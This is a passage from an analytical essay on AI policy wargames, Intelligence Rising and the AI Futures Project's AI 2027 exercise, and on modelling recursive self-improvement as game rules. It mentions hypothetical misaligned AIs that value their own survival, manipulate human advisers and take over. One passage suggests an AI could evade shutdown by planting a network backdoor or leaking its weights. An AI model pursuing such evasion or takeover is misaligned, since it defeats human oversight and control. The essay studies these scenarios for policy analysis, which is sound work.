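Alexander Saeri, a fourth researcher who had not facilitated any of the games, organised the study. He gave the three facilitators summaries of their own forms, and each separately listed answers to three questions, one of which was about recurring storylines and behaviour. The facilitators then met to group their answers.

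The three facilitators sensibly listed their answers separately, but their views were still not independent. They had designed the game together and exchanged lessons for years. They also ruled on the players' actions, recalled the results, and helped write the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and add that the three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. For most findings, they report that something happened "often" or "in most games", without giving a count.

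The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Players with a technical background tended to focus on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets, so the same research rules can produce a faster or slower race depending on who plays.

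Some findings follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. This is weak evidence that real companies will do the same. It is more informative that players in government roles, many of whom knew the subject well, rarely took the chance to act early.

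In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players were already worried about AI safety when they came to the game.

But the rules reward deployment. A team wins by developing AGI safely, and it gains nothing by waiting while a rival may get there first. One of the US players in the game described above realised that a rival's victory would be far better than everyone losing, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. In the same game, China spent years on safety checks, which looks like a delay. If that game was one of the 43, the finding needs an exception, perhaps for a team that has already beaten its rivals and has no reason to hurry. The facilitators had written forms for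 only 17 games, so they could easily have forgotten such a case.

None of this evidence shows whether the game's odds are realistic. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. The study is better evidence of how people bargain, hide their work and cut corners once they believe a breakthrough is close.

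### Ideas and players from outside the tree

Avin and colleagues found that some players were happy to innovate "around" the research system by proposing new products or founding new organisations in the middle of a game. The open-ended policy actions make this possible. Cedar, the laboratory from the imagined game, could use one to announce a training method that needs a tenth of the chips, even though no such method appears on the tree.

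The facilitator would then have to decide things that the tree normally determines, such as whether the method needs earlier research, how many dice Cedar should roll, and whether the other teams can copy the method. CSER lists simpler handling of unusual actions among the later changes to the game, which suggests that the designers found these cases a burden.

Rulings also differ between facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give two examples, the nationalisation of a company and the safety of an advanced AI system. When a US government team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may ask for an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or set the government's soft power against the company's to represent a court case. Nationalisation is usually easier in China. If the United States nationalises its companies in one game but not in another, the reason may simply be that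 the games had different facilitators.

Differences over safety are more serious, because the safety roll can decide whether everyone loses. Two teams could reach AGI with the same research and face different odds of catastrophe. A short table linking completed safety projects to a number on the die would remove much of this variation. Facilitators could still depart from the table when a player had a good argument, as long as they recorded doing so.

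The facilitators also found it harder to keep track of the state of the world online than when everyone was in one room, because they had to follow several video calls and a stream of private messages at once. This makes a secret project or a half-finished agreement more likely to catch them unprepared.

The game has few teams and concentrates on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups have produced many of the most innovative AI systems. They had included Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. Start-ups appear only as shocks that the facilitator announces, so they don't negotiate, recruit staff from the other teams, or decide whether to publish their work. The game has the same difficulty representing companies that release their models openly, such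 as the French firm Mistral.

A shock can still be useful because it lets the facilitator represent progress that no team funded. But the players can't predict or influence it, and they learn nothing about why a small company might overtake a large one. They would learn more about this from a fifth team with little money, a few very good researchers and permission to attempt one risky project per turn. Adding that team would also take more of the facilitator's time.

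### Changes since 2023

In 2023, the designers added a policy tree, a chart of measures for governing advanced AI that draws on recent research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games that used it from their study, so their findings don't show whether it helped government teams act sooner. At a participant's request, the designers also created a separate rule for compute, which they had combined with researchers and data in a team's research capacity.

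Accounts from 2025 describe different teams but no new research rules. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported that players could play as companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and that larger groups could add a team for Google. This partly corrects the neglect of newer firms. The game still used cards and dice and took four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make it shorter had failed. The designers were also struggling to keep up with the pace of AI, which is a particular problem for a technology tree because real laboratories keep developing the technologies at the bottom of it.

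Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity set up in 2022 to develop and run Intelligence Rising, has since worked on a separate game, Science 2030. Google DeepMind helped design the new game and named Intelligence Rising as the example it was building on. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), the programme entry for a June session, describes Science 2030 as a role-playing simulation of the next five years of AI for science. A 2026 documentary is also called *Intelligence Rising*, but the British Council's catalogue entry, *Intelligence Rising* (2026), credits the film's wargame to Marc Warner, who is not among the designers of the game described here.

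## The AI Futures Project exercise: progress on a forecast schedule

In Intelligence Rising, AI advances when a team puts researchers on a project and rolls well, or when the facilitator announces an outside breakthrough. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, AI abilities rise at the pace of a written forecast, with no rolls for breakthroughs, and the players decide how to respond.

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit organisation led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed story of the future its authors considered most likely. In the story, companies automate AI research in 2027. Research then speeds up so much that it soon produces superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything.

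### How a session runs

The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. It starts at the point in the story, April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy, and research is accelerating on both sides.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Others played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable, including at training its successors. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the game.

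Under a strict schedule, each advance is certain to arrive on its forecast date and cannot arrive earlier. Research in Civilization is equally certain, but a player there can bring a discovery forward by spending more on it, which the head of a laboratory cannot do under a schedule. Players instead decide whether to release the new system, whom to tell about it, how far to trust it and whether to try to stop the next one.

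Short rounds let players respond during a takeoff. A four-hour session fits at most eight 30-minute rounds. If each round covers three months, eight rounds span two years, the length of a single turn in Intelligence Rising. An eight-month takeoff would fit inside that one turn, but here it takes nearly three rounds, so a rival government has time to notice it and act.

The speed also makes attention scarce. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes a session at a conference that November, with the takeoff set in 2026, in which he played the head of OpenAI. His team took its concerns about the AI's goals to the president, but the woman playing the president was busy with geopolitics and never replied. Her lack of time to answer would be hard to believe in a game where each turn covered two years.

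The exercise still uses dice, but for other things. Adler rolled at the start for his AI's values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. In Mowshowitz's game, a die roll settled a power struggle over the combined US AI project. His character lost, and he had to continue as Elon Musk.

The roll for the AI's values can matter more than anything the players do. Mowshowitz's game ended well, but he thought this was only because the AI had rolled values close to true morality. He expected the same decisions would have led to disaster with a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. Someone who hears only that humanity survived might credit the players' diplomacy. A facilitator could guard against that mistake by discussing at the end of each session what would have happened under a different roll.

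### When players slow research down

Players can agree to pause research, move staff to safety work or lose the chips they depend on. The facilitator has to change the schedule in response, or the players' decisions would be pointless. The rules for these changes are not public. The AI Futures Project describes the format on its website and offers a form for people who want to run the exercise, but it does not explain how many months a pause adds to the schedule or how much losing a data centre slows research.

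Other people have noticed the gap. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* is a request for a developer, and one commenter who wanted the job complained of "precious little mechanical information". *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a game designer's plans for a larger exercise, and another reader asked for the rules in the discussion.

Players' accounts show that the schedule can change. In one game, an international pause held and superintelligence did not arrive. The players in Mowshowitz's game also agreed to a pause near the end, but he thought it was too loose to work and expected that the AIs would have prevented a stricter one. In a third game, in which missiles destroyed data centres, somebody tracked computing power. The AIs running in OpenAI's data centres made up 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start and more than half at one point. None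 of these accounts gives a formula for converting such shares into research speed, so the facilitator appears to decide the effect by judgment.

A designer who wanted a written rule could count progress in research-months, each equal to the progress the forecast expects in a month at full speed. Suppose superintelligence needs nine research-months from the start of the game and each round lasts three months.

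| What players do | Research-months completed after rounds 1 to 5 | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Race throughout | 3, 6, 9 | End of round 3 |
| Go at half speed from round 2 | 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5, 9 | End of round 5 |
| Stop for rounds 2 and 3, then race | 3, 3, 3, 6, 9 | End of round 5 |

The last two policies both delay superintelligence by six months, but they create different games. During a full stop, diplomats and safety researchers work while AI stays at a level they already know, whereas at half speed the AI keeps changing while they try to understand it.

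Deciding what counts as half speed is difficult. If AI systems already do most of the research, moving half of the human staff to safety may hardly slow it, while moving half of the chips could slow it a great deal. The answer depends on how the forecast models AI's contribution to its own development, and it determines how much time a player loses by choosing safety. A chief executive who expects to lose two weeks by moving staff to safety will probably agree, but one who expects to lose six months probably won't. If the facilitator makes up the figure after the decision, the players have chosen without knowing the delay, and their choice reveals little about how much delay they would accept. The facilitator could fix this by announcing a rough figure beforehand, which would take about a minute.

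One player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, felt limited by the game master's "quick ad-hoc calls" in both an AI Futures game that lasted more than six hours and The Endgame, a 90-minute game designed by D. Scott Phoenix. The player wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies, and thought the two games taught about as much despite their different lengths.

The Endgame shows what a forecast schedule prevents. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, about 40 people played it over three rounds with no rules for resources. A player representing OpenAI could declare that the company was releasing a new model, and only the game master's discretion limited how good it was. With a forecast schedule, nobody can announce superintelligence in the first round. Everyone also shares the same picture of what AI can do each month, so a dozen people can plan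 without first arguing over the technology.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

A player took part in two variants of the exercise, and the humans easily won the first while the AIs easily won the second. In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the player expects the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, called "Optimal China", the worried and competent government was China's, which wanted to avoid both an AI takeover and American dominance. The laboratories, Europe and the safety community behaved as the players expected them to in reality.

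The player's main explanation was bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, China knows that if talks fail, America will probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal in the first game, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes the pause, failure leaves the leading American laboratory free to carry on, as it wanted. China had nothing to offer an American side that didn't care about the risk.

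China also had little time in the second game, which began about nine months before superintelligence, or three rounds of three months each. In that time China had to pressure Washington and close a large gap in computing power. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively by pushing for a deal early.

To calculate the effect of the starting date in a simple case, suppose that negotiators have a 25 per cent chance (an invented figure) of agreeing a treaty in each round, and that a treaty works only if it comes before superintelligence.

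| Game begins | Rounds available | Chance of a treaty in time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months before superintelligence | 3 | 58% |
| 18 months before | 6 | 82% |
| 36 months before | 12 | 97% |

Treaties fail fairly often in games that start late but succeed nearly every time in games that start three years earlier, even though the diplomats are equally skilled in every row. An organiser who starts late may therefore conclude that governments can't cooperate.

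The late start probably did much to defeat China, but comparing the two games can't show how much. The player's account gives no starting date for the first game, different governments led in the two games, and the AI player draws the AI's goals at random from a range that runs from aligned to misaligned. A better test would repeat Optimal China with the same AI goals and a start two years before superintelligence. If China still failed, bargaining power would look like the main cause. Two games described by one player show some outcomes the design can produce, but not how often it produces them.

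The organisers have run over 30 sessions by their own count, but they don't publish a tally of outcomes. Most sessions end with superintelligence, there are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and in a few cases the game escalates to a third world war. The superintelligence result mostly reflects the forecast, in which superintelligence arrives unless somebody prevents it. The cyberattacks are unsurprising in a game that opens with a stolen model. The wars are more informative about the players, because nothing in the schedule requires one.

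### Starting where the forecast weakens

The organisers defend April 2027 as the last point in their story that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene significantly before a company automates research engineering, and that no company is likely to have good enough security to keep China out in the near future. After that point, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. So they forecast the period when they think technical trends matter most, and let players take over when political decisions become decisive.

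This is a sensible division, but AI also keeps improving at the forecast pace in every round after April 2027, the period that the organisers themselves consider harder to predict. Because the game begins after China has stolen the weights, it also can't test some questions, such as whether better security would have been worthwhile, although officials could still act on the answer today.

The exercise also doesn't provide independent support for AI 2027, because the scenario drew on more than a dozen early sessions, involving hundreds of people, and later sessions take their pace of AI progress from it. So if the exercise and the scenario both end with governments handing power to AI, that is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

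The date of superintelligence is only one contested part of the forecast. Mowshowitz found that the result also depended heavily on when particular abilities appeared, especially superhuman persuasion. In Optimal China, the AI became very persuasive early in the game, before it was superhuman. Every important person had an AI adviser by then, and the AIs used disagreements between humans to advance their own goals. The player who described the game wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. If persuasion had appeared two rounds later, the humans might have agreed a treaty first, even if superintelligence had arrived on the same date.

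The schedule includes a capability jump, with AI going from excellent programmer to superintelligence in under a year, but the players can anticipate it. Anyone who has read AI 2027 knows roughly what the next round will bring, whereas a real president would hear from some advisers that progress was about to accelerate sharply and from others that it was about to stall. Having to act before anyone knows which advisers are right is much of what makes governing AI difficult.

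A facilitator could restore that uncertainty by preparing several schedules and choosing one in secret. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter liked the idea of rolling dice for different plausible assumptions. Suppose a die roll gives equal odds of superintelligence after 3, 6 or 12 rounds. With the treaty odds used above, players would reach agreement in time in 79 per cent of games. If superintelligence had not arrived after the third round, they would know that the two slower schedules were equally likely. They would also have to decide in the first round whether to give up a great deal for protection against a danger that might be three years away. Real governments face the same decision, which a single known schedule removes from the game.

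The exercise is also limited by human imagination, because a person has to think of the AI's moves even when the schedule makes it far cleverer than any human. Adler pointed out that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would devise. In one ending of AI 2027, the developers catch a misaligned AI and cut off its shared memory. A reader criticised this ending, asking why the AI had not prepared by planting a backdoor in the company's network or letting a competitor steal its weights. One of the writers replied that nobody had tried this in their wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The absence of a strategy from 30 sessions is therefore weak evidence that a real AI would not use it.

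Like a game with guessed odds, the exercise can show how officials might behave if AI improved this quickly, but not whether AI will. This limit matters because the players have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI Futures Project (2025) reported on a fundraising page that two people had changed career path because of the exercise. The schedule in AI 2027 is also faster than its lead author, Kokotajlo, now expects. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview.

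### Slower schedules

The AI Futures Project has since published a slower scenario. *AI 2040*, released in 2026, recommends what the organisers call Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wants its scenarios to have different default years because it is uncertain about timing. He considers 2030 rather late, but it is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

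Kokotajlo also argued that people should work through plans in this much detail because many ambitious proposals for handling AI prove unworkable once somebody describes step by step how governments would carry them out. Plan A itself was an example. Almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China reach a deal, but Kokotajlo now thinks serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first and make the deal easier to get.

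The game with the cautious American government resembled Plan A in its politics, but an exercise on Plan A's dates would be harder to run. If the 13 years from 2027 to 2040 were divided into eight rounds, each would cover more than a year and a half, which is close to Intelligence Rising's turn length and has the same drawback in a crisis. The facilitator could cover quiet years in a single round and switch to rounds of a few months when a treaty starts to break down. Players would then learn from the change of pace that trouble was coming, unless the facilitator sometimes used short rounds when it wasn't.

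A long delay also leaves more time for surprises. In the discussion under the announcement, a reader objected that researchers might publish a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which no agreement about giant data centres would cover. Somebody else replied that Plan A does try to slow research on algorithms. In the imagined game, Cedar claims to have found such an algorithm. A schedule doesn't include this kind of discovery, so the facilitator would have to decide on the spot whether it eliminated ten years of the plan.

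### Replacing the facilitator with a language model

The AI Futures Project wants to put the exercise online and eventually have millions of people play it. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, it proposed having language models play the other characters, so that a session would not need a facilitator. The game would draw on the AI 2027 scenario and the research behind it, though the team expected it to look and feel very different from the tabletop version.

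Without a facilitator, the designers would have to decide how a pause or a lost data centre affects the schedule, either by writing rules or by letting a language model improvise. Written rules would be open to criticism for the first time. An online game could also run thousands of times with different starting dates, which would show how much the endings depend on each assumption. The results would still reflect how language models play presidents and chief executives, and an error in the forecast would affect every run in the same way.

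Contrary Research already offers a similar game for five teams, set in a world inspired by AI 2027. An AI game master processes all the teams' secret decisions together and narrates what happens. The organisers advertise that the game has no dice and no luck, and that results depend on the quality of each team's strategy. But language models usually vary their answers to the same prompt, so identical decisions could lead to different outcomes. A team that lost because of this variation would probably conclude that its strategy was bad, because no dice roll would show that chance was involved.

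## Turning a model of AI self-improvement into game turns

Research in the AI Futures Project's exercise follows a written schedule based on a calculation. A designer can instead build the calculation into the game, so that research speeds up or slows down depending on what the players do. The facilitator then doesn't have to make up a figure for how much a pause delays research.

The calculation is about recursive self-improvement, a term with several meanings. In a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research. Others apply it only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, or only when research runs without people. An event card reading "recursive self-improvement begins" could therefore mean that programmers have started using AI assistants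 or that the laboratory no longer needs programmers, an ambiguity that a numerical rule avoids.

### The progress multiplier

AI 2027's calculation uses a progress multiplier. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define it by comparing two versions of the same company. The first uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research, the search for ways to get more capability from a given amount of computing. The second can't use any AI built after 2024 for this, although it can still run experiments on AI systems. Neither can add a significant number of chips. If the second company needs five weeks to make the progress the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

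In a game, a three-month turn at a multiplier of 5 yields 15 months of algorithmic progress but no extra chips. If new chips keep arriving at their usual rate, the team also gets three months of growth in compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to training compute. On that assumption, the turn produces about nine months of ordinary progress, so AI as a whole improves three times as fast as usual.

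Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier at four milestones and how long human researchers with a fixed stock of chips would need to get from each milestone to the next. A superhuman coder is at least as good as the best human programmer, works much faster, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard across all of AI research, and a superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human researcher. The calendar times below follow from their median estimates.

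| Stage | Humans alone | Multiplier, start to end | Time if the multiplier rises gradually | Time if it changes only at milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 9.6 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 9.1 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 4.6 months |
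| Whole takeoff | | | 10 months | 23 months |

The forecast raises the multiplier gradually. If a designer prints the four values on milestone cards and lets a team keep its old value until it completes the next card, the takeoff unintentionally becomes more than twice as long as in the forecast. Adding a card halfway through each stage, with multipliers of 11, 79 and 707, shortens the total to 16 months.

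The values are rough. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first listed all the ways such a system could help and multiplied the gains together, which gave 417. That felt too high to them. Two other methods, which relied on small surveys, gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. They estimated how much a shortage of chips slows research from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted by judgment. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster a company would move if everyone were as good as its best researcher. A designer could halve or double the 25 without contradicting any of this evidence.

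### How fast each doubling follows the last

A game that uses milestone cards still follows somebody else's estimates step by step. For progress to build on itself, the designer needs a rule for how much faster research becomes as AI improves. A simple rule depends on one number, $r$, the returns to research. Each time the total research done to date doubles, AI software quality doubles $r$ times.

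Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software quality doubles the research a laboratory completes each month. The rule then has three steps.

1. To double software quality once, the total stock of research must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the laboratory does research twice as fast.
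3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time the next doubling takes, as a multiple of the last:

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

If $r$ is 2, each doubling requires 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the laboratory works twice as fast, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The next takes 4.2 months, then 3, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1. In a game with six-month turns, a team completes one doubling in the first turn, one in the second and four in the third. The doubling times add up to

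$$\frac{6}{1-0.71}\approx 20 \text{ months}$$

however many doublings the facilitator counts. The model has no finite answer after that date, which falls in the middle of the fourth turn.

If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The second takes about eight months and the third about eleven. AI is still doing all the research and still improving, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them.

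| Returns to research, $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in six-month turns 1 to 4 | Model breaks down after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 1, 2, then no finite answer | 15 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1, 1, 4, then no finite answer | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 55 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | never |

A value of 1.2 leads to an explosion and a value of 1 to steady growth, but players cannot tell them apart in the first two years of play, and most games would end before the difference appeared.

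The rule also determines how far caution sets a team back. A team that halves its research effort for a six-month turn falls three months behind where it would have been, and a team that stops falls six months behind. These delays are the same in every turn, but they matter more in later ones. With $r$ at 2, a team with a three-month lead has software twice as good as its rival's after a year and eight times as good after 18 months. A leading team therefore loses much less of its advantage by pausing early than by pausing late.

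### The argument over r

Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1, so they give the designer little basis for choosing between an explosion and a slowdown.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure for AI 2027 is about 4. They compare it with the estimate of Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff in detail, including for the research organisation Forethought. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by the time they wrote. He mainly looks at how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this leaves out new abilities, which the old algorithms might not have reached with any amount of compute. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but they think that is too little.

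They may be right about new abilities, but the 4 comes from a guess about how much research it would take to build an AI that matches human researchers. They assumed that people would need about ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, to match the median researcher at a leading company, and five more to match the best. They calculate that $r$ falls to 2.3 if the second step takes ten years instead. Their range for that step runs up to 25 years, which by the same arithmetic gives about 1.3.

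A designer who copies the 4 into the formula above will also get a faster takeoff than the forecast has. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that each doubling in the AI 2027 model takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 2.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the returns to research effort from growth rates. They use a return of 1, which follows if algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they collect include 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale and tenfold for the whole training process. If research effort triples, these give returns of 0.8 and 2.1, so the choice of study determines whether the game has an intelligence explosion.

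Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a broader criticism, arguing that $r$ is probably near or below 1 once a model includes the need for data and for chips to run experiments. If $r$ started higher, they argued, it would soon drop, and software efficiency would grow less than tenfold before the acceleration ended. They also doubted that companies could automate AI research long before other work, because AI research requires such a wide range of abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies have strong reasons to automate AI research first and can easily get the data. They pointed to coding as one of the jobs that AI has affected most so far. Their reply answers the point about timing fairly well, but it mostly restates their higher estimate of $r$.

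The AI Futures Project has since changed its view, and its newer model separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Better coding helps less and less because the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments, so fast takeoffs depend mainly on taste. In the median case, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

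The project also acknowledged mistakes in AI 2027's model of the years before the superhuman coder. The model left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug made early AI systems speed up research too much. These corrections mainly affect a game that starts today. The exercise begins with the superhuman coder already built, so the lower estimate of how fast research taste improves affects it more.

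The newer model still allows a fast takeoff. It lets chip supplies grow, which shortens the doublings, and Lifland puts the chance of superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding at 60 per cent. Kokotajlo considers it the best model available but trusts it less on how fast takeoff goes than on when it starts. He also expected that little evidence would emerge within a year to settle the matter.

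### Keeping the formula under control

When $r$ is 2, the facilitator needs a result to announce in the fourth turn. The designer can provide one by adding a ceiling or a bottleneck, shortening the turns, or using a card that replaces the formula.

A ceiling limits how good software can become. GATE, an economic model from the research organisation Epoch AI, stops by default at 10,000 times today's efficiency, or about 13 doublings. Davidson's default is a trillion times, or about 40 doublings. In the example with $r$ at 2, a team goes from the lower limit to the higher one in less than a week, so the ceiling determines how powerful the final system is but has almost no effect on when it arrives. Designers have little evidence for either limit. Davidson called his estimates of the limits "especially speculative" in the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion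 be*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Thomas Houlden. He had interviewed people about how much further efficiency could improve and asked others to review the results. He agreed that a much wider range would be fair, with more weight on dramatic explosions.

A bottleneck changes the timing more. The three-step rule assumed that software twice as good does twice as much research. If experiments have to wait for chips, the gain is smaller. Suppose each doubling of software quality multiplies monthly research by $2^a$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. The next doubling then takes

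$$2^{1/r-a}$$

times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if $r \times a$ is greater than 1. With $r$ at 2 and $a$ at 0.5, doublings arrive every six months indefinitely. With $r$ at 1.2, the acceleration disappears once $a$ drops below 0.83, so a fairly mild shortage is enough to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive, which leaves the designer free to choose $a$ and obliged to say so.

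Bottlenecks can also appear partway through. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI speeds up only one part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before. Players would see a rapid advance for a turn or two and then a stall, which tests their judgment better than a curve that only goes up. The designer can produce this pattern by lowering $a$ after, say, the fourth doubling.

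Shorter turns give players more chances to respond. With three-month turns, the four doublings in the third half-year are split between two turns, one in the first and three in the second. This only postpones the problem, because the doublings keep getting shorter. Alternatively, each turn can represent one doubling, with the time it covers announced to the players: six months, then four months, three months, two months and six weeks. A treaty that takes half a year to negotiate would fit into the first turn, but would take three turns if negotiations began in the third. Players would then see diplomacy falling behind research.

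At some point, a written card should replace the formula. The progress multiplier compares AI with unaided human researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland admit they don't know how to use it for discoveries people would never have made. Their scenario takes it to 1,000,000 by 2035, but they say the story would be much the same if it levelled off at 1,000. A game could stop calculating when a team completes its tenth doubling, roughly a thousandfold gain. The facilitator would then turn over a card describing what the system can do, and the remaining turns would be about who controls it.

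The card should also list the fields in which the system is powerful. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy. AI could improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most research skill to carry over to other fields. A designer who uses one score for both kinds of ability adopts their view. To leave the question open, the designer could give each team separate scores for research and for influence in the world, and use a secret roll to decide whether influence rises half as much as research or not at all.

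### A smooth rule, a trigger or a hidden draw

A smooth rule uses a formula to raise the multiplier a little every turn. Players can influence the multiplier by moving staff or chips, and the facilitator needs only a spreadsheet. But players who know $r$ can calculate the date of the explosion as easily as they could read it from a schedule.

A trigger is easier to run because it produces a capability jump without any calculation, which suits a short teaching game. For example, a team's multiplier jumps from 2 to 10 when it completes the superhuman coder. Players who know where the trigger is can race towards it or agree to stop just short of it, as they can with the risk counter in the Civilization V modification.

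Real AI development may not have such a trigger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. It measures the strength of the feedback relative to how quickly further progress becomes difficult, much as $r \times a$ does here. In this model, a laboratory can pass 1 at any level of capability and before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because a company is buying more chips. An agreement in a game to stop "before self-improvement starts" would then be very hard to enforce, a difficulty that is hidden when the trigger is printed on a milestone card.

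A die roll can make a trigger less predictable. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be, or nearly be, a superhuman researcher, which is close to the one-in-six chance of rolling a 1. When a team builds the coder, the facilitator could roll in secret and, on a 1, raise the multiplier straight from 5 to 25. The players would learn the result from how quickly the next project finished.

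Drawing the strength of the feedback before play begins keeps the advantages of the smooth rule and hides the destination. The results of the AI Futures Project's newer model fit roughly on one die:

| Secret roll | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in six-month turns 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1, 1, 4, then replace the formula with a card |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
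| 3 to 6 | 1.2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

After the first turn, all three worlds look the same. If the second turn brings another doubling, the players can rule out the slow world, and the other two are equally likely. They have to decide at those odds whether to accept a burdensome agreement, because the fast world produces four more doublings by the end of the third turn. This seems the best of the three designs for a policy exercise because it makes players act on weak evidence. Publishing the table also lets critics see exactly what the organisers assumed.

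The odds would still come from one small group of forecasters, and they apply to a laboratory whose chip supply stays fixed. An organiser who prefers Davidson's figure of 1.2 or shares Erdil and Barnett's scepticism can quickly change the odds on the die and run the exercise again.

### How much AI speeds up research now

A game that begins in the present also needs a starting multiplier. The figures people cite range from below 1 to 8, but most measure something other than this multiplier.

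The largest figure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The Decoder said the real productivity gain behind the company's figures was unclear. People still have to check what the AI writes, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the company's new bottleneck.

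Staff surveys give smaller numbers. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's researchers estimated a gain of about fourfold in the company's document on its Claude Mythos Preview model. People may be poor judges of their own gains. In early 2025, a METR experiment with experienced programmers found that AI made them less productive. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. A game also leaves out this possibility if it keeps the multiplier at 1 until somebody completes an automation card.

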